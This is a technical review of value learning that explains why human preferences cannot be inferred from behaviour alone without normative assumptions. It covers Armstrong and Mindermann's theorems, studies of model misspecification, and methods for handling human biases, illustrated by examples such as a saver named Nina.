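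When the task is to output a reward function rather than a policy, the most robust choice may not fit the data. It lies in the middle of the reward functions that do fit, and that middle can fall outside the set, as the centre of a ring lies outside the ring. Lazzati and Metelli also built an algorithm, Rob-ReL, for the narrower task of judging how strongly a person prefers one policy to another. They proved limits on how much data and computation it needs, and tried it in a small illustrative experiment.

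The closed bakery example shows a drawback of this caution. Suppose that only two candidates remain, and that going home by the bakery road is worth 4 under one and 10 under the other, while the direct road is worth 5 under both. Choosing the direct road loses at most 5 compared with the other road, and choosing the bakery road loses at most 1, so a robot that must pick one takes the bakery road. It does this even if the second candidate is far-fetched, because the rule ignores how likely each candidate is. Dewey's formula, which weights candidates by their probability, would choose the direct road unless the second candidate had a probability above one in six.

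Lazzati and Metelli use the worst case because they assume only that the true reward function is in a set of candidates, without assigning probabilities to the candidates. Dewey's rule needs a prior, and the data cannot correct a bad prior over reward functions that predict the same behaviour. Each observation multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays where the designers set it.

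## Separating what people want from the mistakes they make

Boltzmann rationality treats mistakes as random, but many mistakes are systematic. Suppose Nina has £300 left each month after paying her bills. She means to save it, but she spends it on clothes and meals out. A system that models her as Boltzmann-rational will conclude that she prefers spending, and each further month of data will make it more confident. To reach a different conclusion, it needs a model of people in which someone can want one thing and regularly do another.

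### The easy goal inference problem

Christiano posed a version of this problem, called the easy goal inference problem, that removes every practical obstacle. A system has unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations, and it must find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano considered this problem wide open. It would be very hard even if the person were simplified and made fairly simple decisions in a toy world.

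Nina's table records that she spends the £300 in months when it arrives in her current account, and that she would leave it alone if her employer paid it straight into a savings account. The table even includes her answer to every question anyone could ask her, but no entry is marked as a mistake.

A system that only imitates Nina can copy the table, but one meant to do better than her must depart from it somewhere, and its model of her mistakes determines where. If that model treats her spending as the mistake, the system should help her save. If it treats the untouched savings account as the mistake, the system should help her get the money out. This is why Christiano called the error model "the main affair".

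Machine learning normally selects models by how well they predict, but that doesn't help us work out what Nina wants. She might want to save but give in to any temptation within easy reach, or she might want to spend but never get round to moving money between accounts. Models based on either explanation predict what she does with both accounts, and with enough effort someone could extend them to cover the rest of the table.

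Christiano also doubted that anyone could write down the right error model by hand. Human decisions come from a messy set of interacting processes that evolution shaped, and the most principled answer to what the brain optimises may be something like reproductive success, which isn't what anyone is looking for. To Christiano, listing all the ways people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals seemed no easier than modelling human behaviour completely.

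A simple model of human error is roughly right for narrow tasks such as driving, because drivers want to reach their destination and are fairly good at it. Christiano did not expect such a model to work for designing a city or running a company, because the consequences of those decisions spread far beyond any simple domain.

### Planners and rewards

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves theorems about this difficulty. It describes a person by a pair $(p,R)$. The reward function $R$ gives every action in every state a number between −1 and 1. The planner $p$ maps a reward function to a policy, so it contains all of the person's rationality, ignorance and bias. A pair fits the person if $p(R)=\pi$, where $\pi$ is the person's actual policy. The system is given $\pi$ and a perfect description of the environment,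 and has to split $\pi$ into a planner and a reward function.

Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. To prove this, choose the planner that ignores its input and always returns $\pi$. Nina's behaviour therefore rules out no reward function. If people were perfectly rational, watching them in varied environments would narrow the possibilities. Here it need not, because the policy already covers every situation, and every pair of planner and reward function that fits the policy produces the same behaviour in all of them.

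A Bayesian system has the same trouble. To learn from Nina's behaviour, it needs the probability of that behaviour under each reward function:

$$P(\pi\mid R)=\sum_p P(\pi\mid R,p)\,P(p)$$

This depends on $P(p)$, the prior probability of each planner, which her behaviour cannot supply.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three degenerate pairs of planner and reward function that fit any policy $\pi$. The first combines the indifferent planner $p_\pi$, which returns $\pi$ whatever its input, with a reward of zero for everything. The second combines the greedy planner $p_g$, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward function $R_\pi$ that gives 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. The third negates both parts of the second. Its planner $-p_g$ takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and its reward function $-R_\pi$ gives −1 for whatever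 the person does and 0 for anything else, so the policy stays the same.

| Pair | What Nina wants | How she chooses | What a system serving that reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(p_\pi,0)$ | Nothing | By fixed habit | Anything, since every outcome scores zero |
| $(p_g,R_\pi)$ | To do exactly what she does | She always picks the best action | Keep her spending the £300 |
| $(-p_g,-R_\pi)$ | To do anything else | She always picks the worst action | Stop her spending, and drain any savings she would have left alone |

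Nina never makes a mistake under the first two pairs, and every choice she makes is a mistake under the last. People wouldn't call any of these a sensible account of her, but all three predict her behaviour perfectly.

A system that cannot rule out any reward function also cannot put a low limit on its regret. Armstrong and Mindermann take this result from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, who studied agents that receive false reward signals, such as a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower. If any true reward could lie behind any signal, the agent learns nothing from the signal. A person's policy is similarly uninformative if any planner could have produced it. Whatever policy $\pi'$ the system follows, its regret satisfies

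$$\max_{R}\ \mathrm{Reg}(\pi',R)\ \ge\ \frac12\ \max_{\pi'',R}\ \mathrm{Reg}(\pi'',R)$$

Some reward function makes the system's regret at least half as large as the worst regret of any policy. The proof pairs each reward function with its opposite. Suppose a system moves a share $x$ of Nina's £300 into savings. If she wants to save, the result is worth $x$, and if she wants the opposite, it is worth $1-x$. The regrets are therefore $1-x$ and $x$, which add up to 1. At least one of them must be a half or more, so the system can do no better than split the money evenly. Everitt and colleagues apply the same addition to whole policies, since whatever a policy gains under one reward function it loses under the opposite one.

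This result is a worst case over all reward functions, however far-fetched. It does not show how likely a large regret is, and the proof fails if designers can rule out the mirror-image reward functions.

### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

Scientists can also fit many theories to the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. This rule might exclude strange accounts of Nina. Armstrong and Mindermann tested it with Kolmogorov complexity, written $K$, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object.

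Every pair that fits Nina contains her policy, since a program can recover the policy by applying the planner to the reward function. No fitting pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy. Going the other way, a program that already has the policy needs only a few more lines to build each degenerate pair, such as "ignore the input and return this policy" or "give 1 for following this policy". The degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as any fitting pair can be. If these conversions never add more than $c$ bits in some programming language, then for every pair $(p,R)$ that fits,

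$$K(p_\pi,0)\ \le\ K(p,R)+c$$

The same holds for the two greedy pairs. A similar argument applies to sensible accounts. If $(p,R)$ fits the behaviour, so does $(-p,-R)$, and their complexities differ by at most $c$. For example, one account is that Nina wants to save but gives in to temptation. The reversed account is that she wants to be penniless, pursues the opposite of what she wants, and gives in to temptation while doing so. Her behaviour is the same under both accounts, but a system that believed the reversed one would try to empty her savings.

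Armstrong and Mindermann considered other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time doesn't penalise the indifferent pair, which runs as fast as the policy itself. It seems to penalise the greedy pairs, because the planner has to run the policy once for every available action, but they can be nearly as fast if the planner has access to the reward function's code. Requiring only a simple reward function favours the indifferent pair, whose reward is always zero, while requiring only a simple planner favours the greedy ones. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex excludes all three pairs, but a mixture that is indifferent in some situations and greedy in the others could still meet that requirement.

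### How much of the argument is proved

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate pairs fit any policy and that, in a suitable language, they are among the simplest pairs that do. They also prove that reversing a pair barely changes its complexity. They conjecture that the reasonable pair, the one that matches people's judgements about Nina's wants and weaknesses, is more complex than the degenerate ones. They support this with qualitative arguments rather than a proof, because anybody who could define "reasonable" formally would probably have solved the problem already.

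A pair's complexity depends on the choice of language. Somebody could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the reasonable pair and everything else takes a very long program. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring $c$ to be small, but how small is a matter of intuition. Under the standard simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a pair's probability, so a difference of 20 bits means odds of about a million to one. Being within $c$ bits of the simplest pair is therefore a weak result unless $c$ is only a few bits.

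A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference where the paper appeared in 2018, raised this problem about the submitted version. The reviewer wanted an upper limit on the constant and objected that the submission assumed the complexity of the reasonable pair without justification. The reviewer still expected the central claim to hold and found the authors' explanation of the assumption convincing.

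That explanation depends on how much information a reasonable pair contains. In an experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. This is anchoring, a bias towards an irrelevant number. *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* illustrates the difficulty with a chocolate auction. Suppose a bidder offers €30 for a bar after hearing a low number and €40 after hearing a high one. Perhaps the bar is worth €30 to them and the high number inflates their bid, or perhaps it is worth €40 and the low number deflates it. The bids fit both accounts, so a reasonable pair must include information about which is right, for every bias in every situation. Degenerate pairs don't need this information, because under them either nothing or everything is a mistake.

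The reasonable pair must be more complex than the policy unless a short rule can extract these judgements from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that one exists, partly because people disagree about the judgements. Joan Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about which choice was rational in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choices between gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

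A serious objection to this reasoning is that the reasonable pair is complex, but so is the policy, which describes a whole brain's response to every possible situation. The shortest program that produces Nina's behaviour might work by representing her goals and her weaknesses and then computing what she does. In that case the reasonable pair would be the simplest, and the degenerate ones would be slightly longer because they would have to contain it. Degenerate explanations also exist in physics, such as a single law that dictates every event in the history of the universe and needs no initial conditions, but few people see them as a reason to give up on simplicity there.

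The comparison with physics is limited, because physicists can often choose between theories by running another experiment, whereas all the pairs that fit Nina's policy predict the same behaviour in every experiment. Even if the objection succeeds, sign reversal remains a problem. Code that searches for the largest number is about as long as code that searches for the smallest, so simplicity offers little reason to think that people pursue what they want rather than avoid it. Designers have to add that assumption, however obvious it seems.

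### Assumptions that people already share

Most people who heard about Nina would probably agree that she wants to save and has trouble doing it. The theorems apply to human observers as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions, and compare the need for them to David Hume's argument that facts alone cannot establish what ought to be.

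Armstrong developed the idea in a series of essays. *Normative assumptions: regret* defines a normative assumption as one that distinguishes between pairs of planner and reward function that produce the same policy. Since no observation of behaviour can confirm the assumption, it becomes part of the definition of what the person wants. Designers can put it into the prior or into a special rule for updating on certain kinds of evidence.

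The essay's example is the assumption that expressions of regret are accurate. Somebody receives either a sword or an iPhone at random, and says they are happy with the sword or unhappy with the phone. They never chose between the gifts, and they might just like making those sounds. Under the assumption that expressions of regret are accurate, the system can infer that they prefer the sword. It still can't rule out that the person wants the sword and wants to lie about it, but is so bad at getting what they want that they tell the truth.

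Suppose this person also repeatedly gets chances to make the sword more likely and takes them. The system would now need one planner for how they pursue gifts and a contrary one for how they talk about them. It is simpler to assume they are competent at both. A preference for simplicity becomes useful again once the normative assumption has settled what the person wants in a few cases.

The same assumption would let a system treat Nina's regret at the end of the month as evidence that she wants to save. But people sometimes express feelings they don't have, as when they praise a present they dislike, and Nina may express regret because she thinks she ought to. Specifying when regret is sincere brings back much of the complexity that the assumption removed. Designers would also need other assumptions to balance this one, since a system designed only to reduce Nina's regret could do so by making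 her forget her plans.

It is unclear how many assumptions a system would need to tell preferences from mistakes. Armstrong's *Learning human preferences: optimistic and pessimistic scenarios* (2020) describes an optimistic case in which designers label a few examples, such as anchoring as a bias, and the system generalises from them. In its pessimistic case, preferences, beliefs and biases are so entangled that even a large set of examples would not separate them.

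### Asking people

Nina could tell the system that she wants to save. Christiano's table already includes everything she would say, so her words add no data in principle. But the system now treats some of her actions as true reports about her values, rather than as ordinary behaviour that any planner might have produced. This is another normative assumption. It is plausible, but people sometimes lie or deceive themselves.

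Designers might train the system on statements that other people have labelled as honest or dishonest. *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives* objects that the labels are human statements too, so the same doubts apply to them. Asking people to reflect first raises a similar problem. In the philosopher John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, people adjust their principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two agree. But the order of questions can change how people assess their own values, so the same questions might lead to different conclusions, and somebody has to decide which kind of reflection counts.

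The essay uses anchoring to examine how people judge whether behaviour is biased or rational. In the standard experiment, a random number changes what buyers will pay. In an imagined variant, the seller compliments some buyers and insults others, and those who are complimented pay more. In another, the exchange is also broadcast publicly. The effect on the price could be the same in all three, but the essay classes the first as a bias, the last as perfectly rational, and the second as somewhere in between. On this view, rationality is largely a theory about what should not matter to a decision. The theory rules out a random number as a reason to pay more or less, but may allow a public insult. People apply this theory easily but would find it hard to write down.

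In everyday life, what people do, what they say and what they regret often point to similar values, so it may matter little which of them we use as evidence. *Why we need a theory of human values* warns that a powerful AI could put people in situations so unfamiliar that the three no longer agree. Designers would then need to know which one to trust and why.

### Looking inside the brain

Two people can act alike for different reasons, and their brains might show the difference. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand but faces an unusually confident opponent, Bob. She calls instead of folding, so they compare hands. Perhaps she wants money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she wants to charm Bob by letting him win and has concluded from his manner that he holds the better hand. In this situation the two reward functions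 are exact opposites.

An observer with access to Alice's algorithm could tell what she wants, but only if they knew which variable represents her chance of winning. In one version, she estimates that chance from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Neurons are not labelled with what they represent, so access to Alice's brain would not be enough by itself.

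*Learning human preferences: black-box, white-box, and structured white-box access* distinguishes three levels of knowledge about an agent. Black-box knowledge covers what the agent does in every situation. White-box knowledge adds the mechanism inside, and structured white-box knowledge adds labels for its parts, such as "beliefs" and "preferences". Favouring simplicity can help infer a mechanism from behaviour, but it is a poor way to choose labels. The simplest labelling may reduce beliefs and preferences to parts that only pass information along and assign everything else to the part that selects actions, which is almost the same as the indifferent planner.

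The essay's remedy is to build more of the ordinary meaning of these words into the system. For example, preferences usually change more slowly than beliefs, so a part of the brain that changes with every new observation is a poor candidate for preferences. Each such requirement rules out some bad labellings. However, the approach assumes that preferences correspond to parts of the mechanism. One reader suggested that they might instead be something onlookers calculate from many parts at once, in which case no single part could correctly be labelled a preference.

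### Learning from people whose goals are known

Researchers can avoid guessing at the planner if they already know the reward. Rawat and Rust describe a case in which a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise. Knowing this reward helps to identify the player's beliefs.

In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a neural network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using many examples of behaviour paired with the correct rewards. This means they don't need to specify a model of human behaviour. They prove that, with enough data and under standard assumptions, the method makes the best possible inferences from behaviour of the same kind as the examples.

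The theorem about planners still holds, but the paired examples now serve as a normative assumption. A researcher who tells somebody to move a block onto a shelf knows what a good result is, but nobody can supply the correct reward for Nina's finances without first deciding what she wants. The method also assumes that people make mistakes in the same way during training and afterwards. A network that learned from clumsy block-stacking would have little basis for interpreting how someone manages money.

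### Inferring values from other values

Even a system that interpreted every action correctly would learn only part of what someone values, because people care about many outcomes they never get a chance to respond to, including the effects of technologies that do not exist yet. De Font-Reaulx calls this the value generalisation problem in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025). Statistical methods can fill some gaps, as when Spotify predicts which unfamiliar bands a listener will enjoy, but they have no data on unprecedented events.

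De Font-Reaulx argues that values have a structure that makes them predictable. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin does not want a scorpion in the bedroom, because the cousin almost certainly values other things, such as staying healthy. Similarly, if Miriam wants to avoid flu and believes that a vaccine would help, an observer can infer that she values being vaccinated. Standard inverse reinforcement learning might record the vaccination itself as rewarding and learn nothing about her attitude to flu.

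In de Font-Reaulx's formula, the value $V(o)$ of an outcome $o$ is its intrinsic value $r(o)$ plus its expected effect on other outcomes $x_i$ that the person cares about:

$$V(o)=r(o)+\sum_i \mathrm{Impact}(o,x_i)$$

$\mathrm{Impact}(o,x)$ is the expected value connected with $x$ if $o$ happens, minus the expected value if it does not, using the person's own beliefs. Suppose Miriam values having flu at −10 and not having it at 0, and believes her risk is 10% with the vaccine and 40% without it. If she is indifferent to injections themselves, the vaccine is worth $-1-(-4)=3$ to her. It would be worth nothing to her if she believed she was already immune.

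This is a promising way to extend what a system knows to new situations. It works best for disasters, since an event that would destroy nearly everything people value is bad under almost any estimate of their values. The method adds the assumption that people's values depend on one another roughly as expected-value calculations would require, and de Font-Reaulx cites a body of neuroscience research in support. The system also has to know the person's beliefs and which things they value for their own sake.

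The formula cannot supply those starting values, so normative assumptions have to set them before it can help. Reversing the sign of every intrinsic value also reverses every value derived from them, so a system that began with Miriam's intrinsic values reversed would confidently extend the error to every new outcome.

False beliefs raise a further problem, which de Font-Reaulx leaves open. Somebody may want to smoke only because they believe it hardly affects their health. Nina might be content to spend her £300 in some months because she wrongly believes her pension will be generous. An assistant that follows her current wishes helps her towards an old age she would not choose if she knew the facts, but if it follows the wishes she would have with accurate beliefs, it acts against what she wants now.

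## What a slightly wrong model of people does to the result

No model of human behaviour will match people exactly. Researchers call this mismatch misspecification, and it is a serious problem for value learning if a small amount can badly distort the inferred values.

In 2017 the machine-learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans explained why good predictions don't rule this out. An algorithm can check its predictions against what people do, but it never observes their values. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which they simply enjoy boring tasks predicts 99% of their actions correctly. A model that includes the goal could get all 100 right, but a few small mistakes about how the person plans would bring it below 99%, and the algorithm would select the wrong model. One objection is that a model with the right goal might also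 predict the details of the work better. Steinhardt and Evans took this seriously, but noted that similar hopes had failed in language modelling, where models built around grammatical trees had predicted text worse than models that treated it as a sequence of words.

Steinhardt and Evans's main example is Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task such as writing a paper. The work lowers her utility by 1, and finishing brings a reward $R$ that is slightly larger the sooner she does it. A perfectly rational person would do the task on the first day or never, but Alice leaves it until the last. They gave her choices to two Bayesian algorithms. One assumed that she chose optimally apart from random mistakes. After six days of waiting, it assigned a very high probability to $R$ being below 1, meaning that she didn't care enough about the task to do it. When she finished on day nine, it attributed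 all her choices to noise, and its estimate of $R$ returned to roughly its starting value.

The other algorithm allowed for hyperbolic discounting, in which people give the present much more weight than even the near future. In a simple version, an unpleasant task $d$ days away seems $1/(1+kd)$ times as bad as it would today. With $k=1$, the work seems half as bad to Alice if she leaves it until tomorrow. She faces the same comparison every morning, so she keeps planning to start the next day. This algorithm never assigned a high probability to Alice not caring.

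### How much error the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors the three standard human models can absorb. Let $f$ be the model that the algorithm assumes and $g$ the process that really produces the person's behaviour. Each turns a reward function into a policy. If the true reward function is $R^*$, the algorithm observes the policy $g(R^*)$ and settles on some reward function $R_h$ for which

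$$f(R_h)=g(R^*)$$

The assumed model tolerates the error if every such $R_h$ is good enough. Skalse and Abate used two standards for "good enough". The weaker requires $R_h$ to have the same optimal policies as $R^*$, and the stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order as $R^*$ does.

Suppose a model meets a standard when it is correct. They proved that it also meets the standard when it is misspecified if and only if the person behaves as someone with an equivalent reward function would if the model were true. For example, an algorithm that assumes a $\beta$ five times too high will infer rewards that are five times too small, but it will still rank policies correctly.

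| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None, and the ranking is uncertain even without an error |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong $\beta$ only |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong weight on entropy only |

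The Boltzmann model is the most robust to being slightly wrong. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of an agent that usually takes the best action and otherwise picks at random. An algorithm that wrongly assumes this agent is Boltzmann-rational will still find the right optimal policies, because the agent's most frequent action is its best one. That condition fails for Nina if she wants to save, because she spends the £300 in most months. The model therefore tolerates many kinds of noise, but not a bias strong enough to make the worse action the usual one.

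None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, except in trivial environments. A person's false beliefs can cause the second kind of error, because people plan based on what they believe about the world. Steinhardt and Evans describe somebody who walks to a café that has already closed. An algorithm that assumes they knew it was closed must attribute the trip to something else, such as a love of walking.

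Designers can sometimes avoid these failures by restricting the possible reward functions. For instance, if only one transition earns any reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are optimal. Some narrow tasks with a single goal nearly meet this condition, but a person's values as a whole do not.

### When a tiny error reverses the result

The 2022 analysis treats two reward functions as either equivalent or not, so it does not distinguish small errors from large ones. It presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would lead to a nearly correct ranking of policies. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proved that this is not guaranteed. On the paper's scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means direct opposites, the error can reach at least 0.5 if the person's discount factor differs even slightly from the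 assumed one and actions affect what happens next.

The bakery road shows how this can happen. Suppose the walker's true rewards are the extreme ones, 91 for reaching the bakery and −95 for the walk home from it. These make the bakery road better than the direct one at a discount factor of 0.9 but worse at 0.91. If the walker acts as though the factor were 0.91, they go straight home. An algorithm that assumes 0.9 then infers that they prefer the direct road, although their true rewards favour the bakery road at 0.9.

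The example depends on large rewards that almost cancel, but this can happen in real decisions. Someone deciding whether to take a degree weighs years of work against decades of benefits, and a slight difference in how they discount the future could change the decision.

Another theorem in the same paper covers any error that changes the policy only slightly, including the error from estimating a policy from limited data. A human model can tolerate such errors only if very different reward functions always produce clearly different policies. Skalse and Abate prove that this is never true of a continuous model, one in which small changes in the rewards cause only small changes in behaviour. The Boltzmann and maximum-causal-entropy models are both continuous.

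With $\beta=1$, an almost indifferent guest who values tea at 1.001 and coffee at 1 orders tea 50.025% of the time, and a guest with those values swapped orders it 49.975% of the time. Their reward functions are as far apart as possible, but an error of 0.05 percentage points is enough to mistake one guest for the other.

Serving either guest the wrong drink makes them worse off by only 0.001. The distance makes this confusion look worse than it is because it compares the order of the policies and ignores how much the person cares about the difference. But people who care a great deal can also choose each option about equally often if they choose almost at random, as some may do when they pick a pension fund. A small error in the human model could then reverse the inferred preference on something that matters to them.

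### A more favourable result

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They described the reward function with a list of parameters $\theta$ and measured error in the human model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

Hong and colleagues also give a worst case for continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any assumed model and any finite record of behaviour, they construct a true human model arbitrarily close to the assumed one that makes the squared error in the inferred parameters more than half of the largest possible. The two models differ only in the probabilities they give to the exact actions in the record. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, since a person who often presses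 a pedal with a certain force will also often press it very slightly harder.

Their favourable theorem assumes that the true and assumed policies are strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. Roughly, this means that if raising a parameter has started to make an action less likely, raising it further never makes the action more likely again. Somebody who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. Under this assumption, the expected error in the inferred parameters $\tilde\theta$ has a limit proportional to the average divergence between the true policy $\pi^*$ and the assumed one $\tilde\pi$:

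$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\ \le\ \frac{2}{c}\ \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big]$$

The constant $c$ measures how strongly the assumption holds. Halving the error in the human model halves the limit, so work on better models is worthwhile.

However, the limit can be too high to be useful. Hong and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the divergence that a wrong discount factor can cause. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.989, that limit is about 73, whereas the divergence between always taking the same action and choosing among the four at random is 1.4. The limit is therefore of little use for people who plan far ahead.

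The experimental results were more encouraging than these numbers. In one set of experiments, simulated people crossed a grid towards a goal of unknown value, past lava and a safer stopping point worth 1. Some overestimated their control over their movements, and others were short-sighted. In another set, players of the game Lunar Lander aimed for a pad whose position the algorithm had to infer. The researchers also recorded ten real players and trained a policy to imitate them. These players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the assumed model moved from near-perfect play towards this policy, the error in the inferred position fell, and small errors in the model never led to a terrible estimate.

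In each experiment, the algorithm had to find only one unknown number. Skalse and Abate also object that the theory assumes a single reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true, and that it measures error by the ordinary distance between parameters. By that measure, doubling every reward can be a large error even though it changes no decision, and a reward function with tiny values is close to its own opposite. Hong and colleagues list both the assumption and the error measure as limitations.

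The two sets of results are compatible. If designers know the form of the reward function and lack only a few numbers, as in many narrow tasks, a roughly correct human model may be enough. Ambitious value learning has to consider far more reward functions, and the guarantees don't hold for these.

### Modelling particular biases

The obvious remedy is to put known biases into the model. In 2016, Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman did this for agents that discount the future approximately hyperbolically. According to Schwarzer and colleagues, this line of work also showed that people easily recognise and allow for one another's mistakes.

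In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested how much a correct model of a bias would help. They used simulated people because nobody can check an inference against a real person's reward function. Experimenters could ask people what they value, but would have to guess which biases had affected the answers. Chan and colleagues took the rule a rational planner uses to calculate the value of each state and changed one part at a time. Altering the transition probabilities produced optimists and people who overestimated their control, and shortening the planning horizon produced short-sighted people.

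In 20 randomly generated environments, seven of the eight biases the researchers tested made the reward function easier to infer, at some strength, than rational behaviour did, provided the algorithm knew the bias. The researchers had expected rational behaviour to be the most informative.

A driving simulation by Chan and colleagues suggests why short-sighted people can reveal more about their preferences. The driver had to merge between two cars and had one of four reward functions, which differed in how much weight they put on speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four. One who planned only three steps ahead would go off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. The inference algorithm's score was minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function, so lower scores are better. Giving all four functions equal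 probability scores 1.386. The algorithm scored 1.383 with the far-sighted driver and 0.690 with the short-sighted one, which is about as good as ruling out two of the four candidates.

This advantage disappears if the algorithm has the wrong model of people. When it treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. But in many cases, assuming the right type of bias with the wrong strength still worked much better than assuming Boltzmann rationality, and one model of short-sightedness could be used in place of another. These results are averages over a limited set of candidate reward functions, so they don't conflict with Skalse and Abate's proof that a slightly wrong discount factor can be disastrous.

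### Learning biases from data

Psychologists have not catalogued every bias, so Rohin Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn them. The planner and the reward function cannot be separated using behaviour alone, so their first method used examples with known rewards. As Schwarzer and colleagues describe it, a neural network with a built-in planning procedure learns to predict the policy that a certain kind of person will follow for a given reward function. Given a new policy, the algorithm keeps the network fixed and adjusts the reward function until the predicted policy matches the observed one. Chan and colleagues report that this improved only slightly on assuming Boltzmann rationality, and that Shah's group attributed the small gain to the learned planner being more brittle than exact planning.

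Schwarzer and colleagues' method, supervised reward inference, skips the planner and learns to infer rewards directly from behaviour. They compared it with Shah's method on Shah's grid tasks, using six kinds of biased demonstrator and a noisy version of each. Their method matched or beat Shah's in every case and came close to the maximum score.

Another test used a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and move it to a target. The demonstrations were only gestures, in which the arm reached towards the target without picking anything up. A robot trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.822, where 1 means reaching the target and 0 means getting no closer. One trained on the true rewards scored 0.903, while robots that imitated the gestures scored 0 or less.

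This took 1,280 training tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states labelled with their correct rewards. In another test on the same kind of task, the arm circled a wrong position in every demonstration. The score was 0.78 with the full data but 0.02 with 80 tasks and 100 labelled states in each.

### Giving less weight to biased judgements

An algorithm can also give less weight to judgements that a bias has probably distorted, without modelling how the bias works. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to training language models. People compare pairs of answers, and a neural network called a reward model learns to score answers so that the scores predict which one people will choose. Developers usually assume Boltzmann rationality with the same $\beta$ for every comparison.

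No single value of $\beta$ can correct a bias that most people share. In a well-known puzzle, people read about Linda, an outspoken woman who cares about social justice. Most say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which can't be true because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If three out of four people choose the wrong answer, the reward model fits their choices best by scoring it $\log 3/\beta$ higher than the right one. A different $\beta$ changes the size of this gap but not which answer scores higher. If $\beta$ can vary between comparisons, the right answer scores higher if the choices in its favour have a $\beta$ more than three times that of the others.

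Horter and colleagues had a language model estimate the probability $D$ that a bias had influenced each choice, and then set

$$\beta=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-k(D_0-D)\big)}$$

As $D$ rises past the threshold $D_0$, $\beta$ falls from near 1 to near 0, and $k$ controls how sharply it falls. The simulated training data contained three biased choices for every correct one, and the trained models then answered 2,900 questions covering 29 biases. With a fixed $\beta$, the model got about 1.8% of them right. With the adjusted $\beta$, it got 67.6% right, compared with 42.4% before any of this training.

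The gain depended on how well the judge recognised each bias. For the 21 biases it recognised more than 85% of the time, accuracy was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed $\beta$. For the four on which it was close to guessing, accuracy hardly changed. The test questions also had known right answers, whereas in disputes about values the judge would itself determine which preferences count as mistakes. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism when a language model overrules what people explicitly chose. They defend the method by saying they apply it only where long-running psychological research has found people to be less rational.

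### People who are still learning

Most of these methods assume that a person's policy stays the same while the algorithm observes them. But people are often still finding out what they like. Someone might try several genres of film before settling on thrillers, and an algorithm that treats them as an expert will mistake their early experiments for preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from such a person's choices alone.

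They first assumed that the person is a no-regret learner, whose average regret per choice shrinks towards zero as the choices accumulate. An observer can find this person's best action by always predicting that it is the last one they chose. In the simplest setting, if the learner's total regret after $T$ choices is at most $f(T)$, an observer who follows these predictions has a total regret of at most $1+f(T)$, because the observer makes the same choices one step later.

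No method is guaranteed to recover the full reward function from behaviour. For any prediction method, there is some no-regret learner for whom the average error in the predicted rewards never disappears. For example, a viewer who settles on thrillers never shows what they would choose if no thrillers were available.

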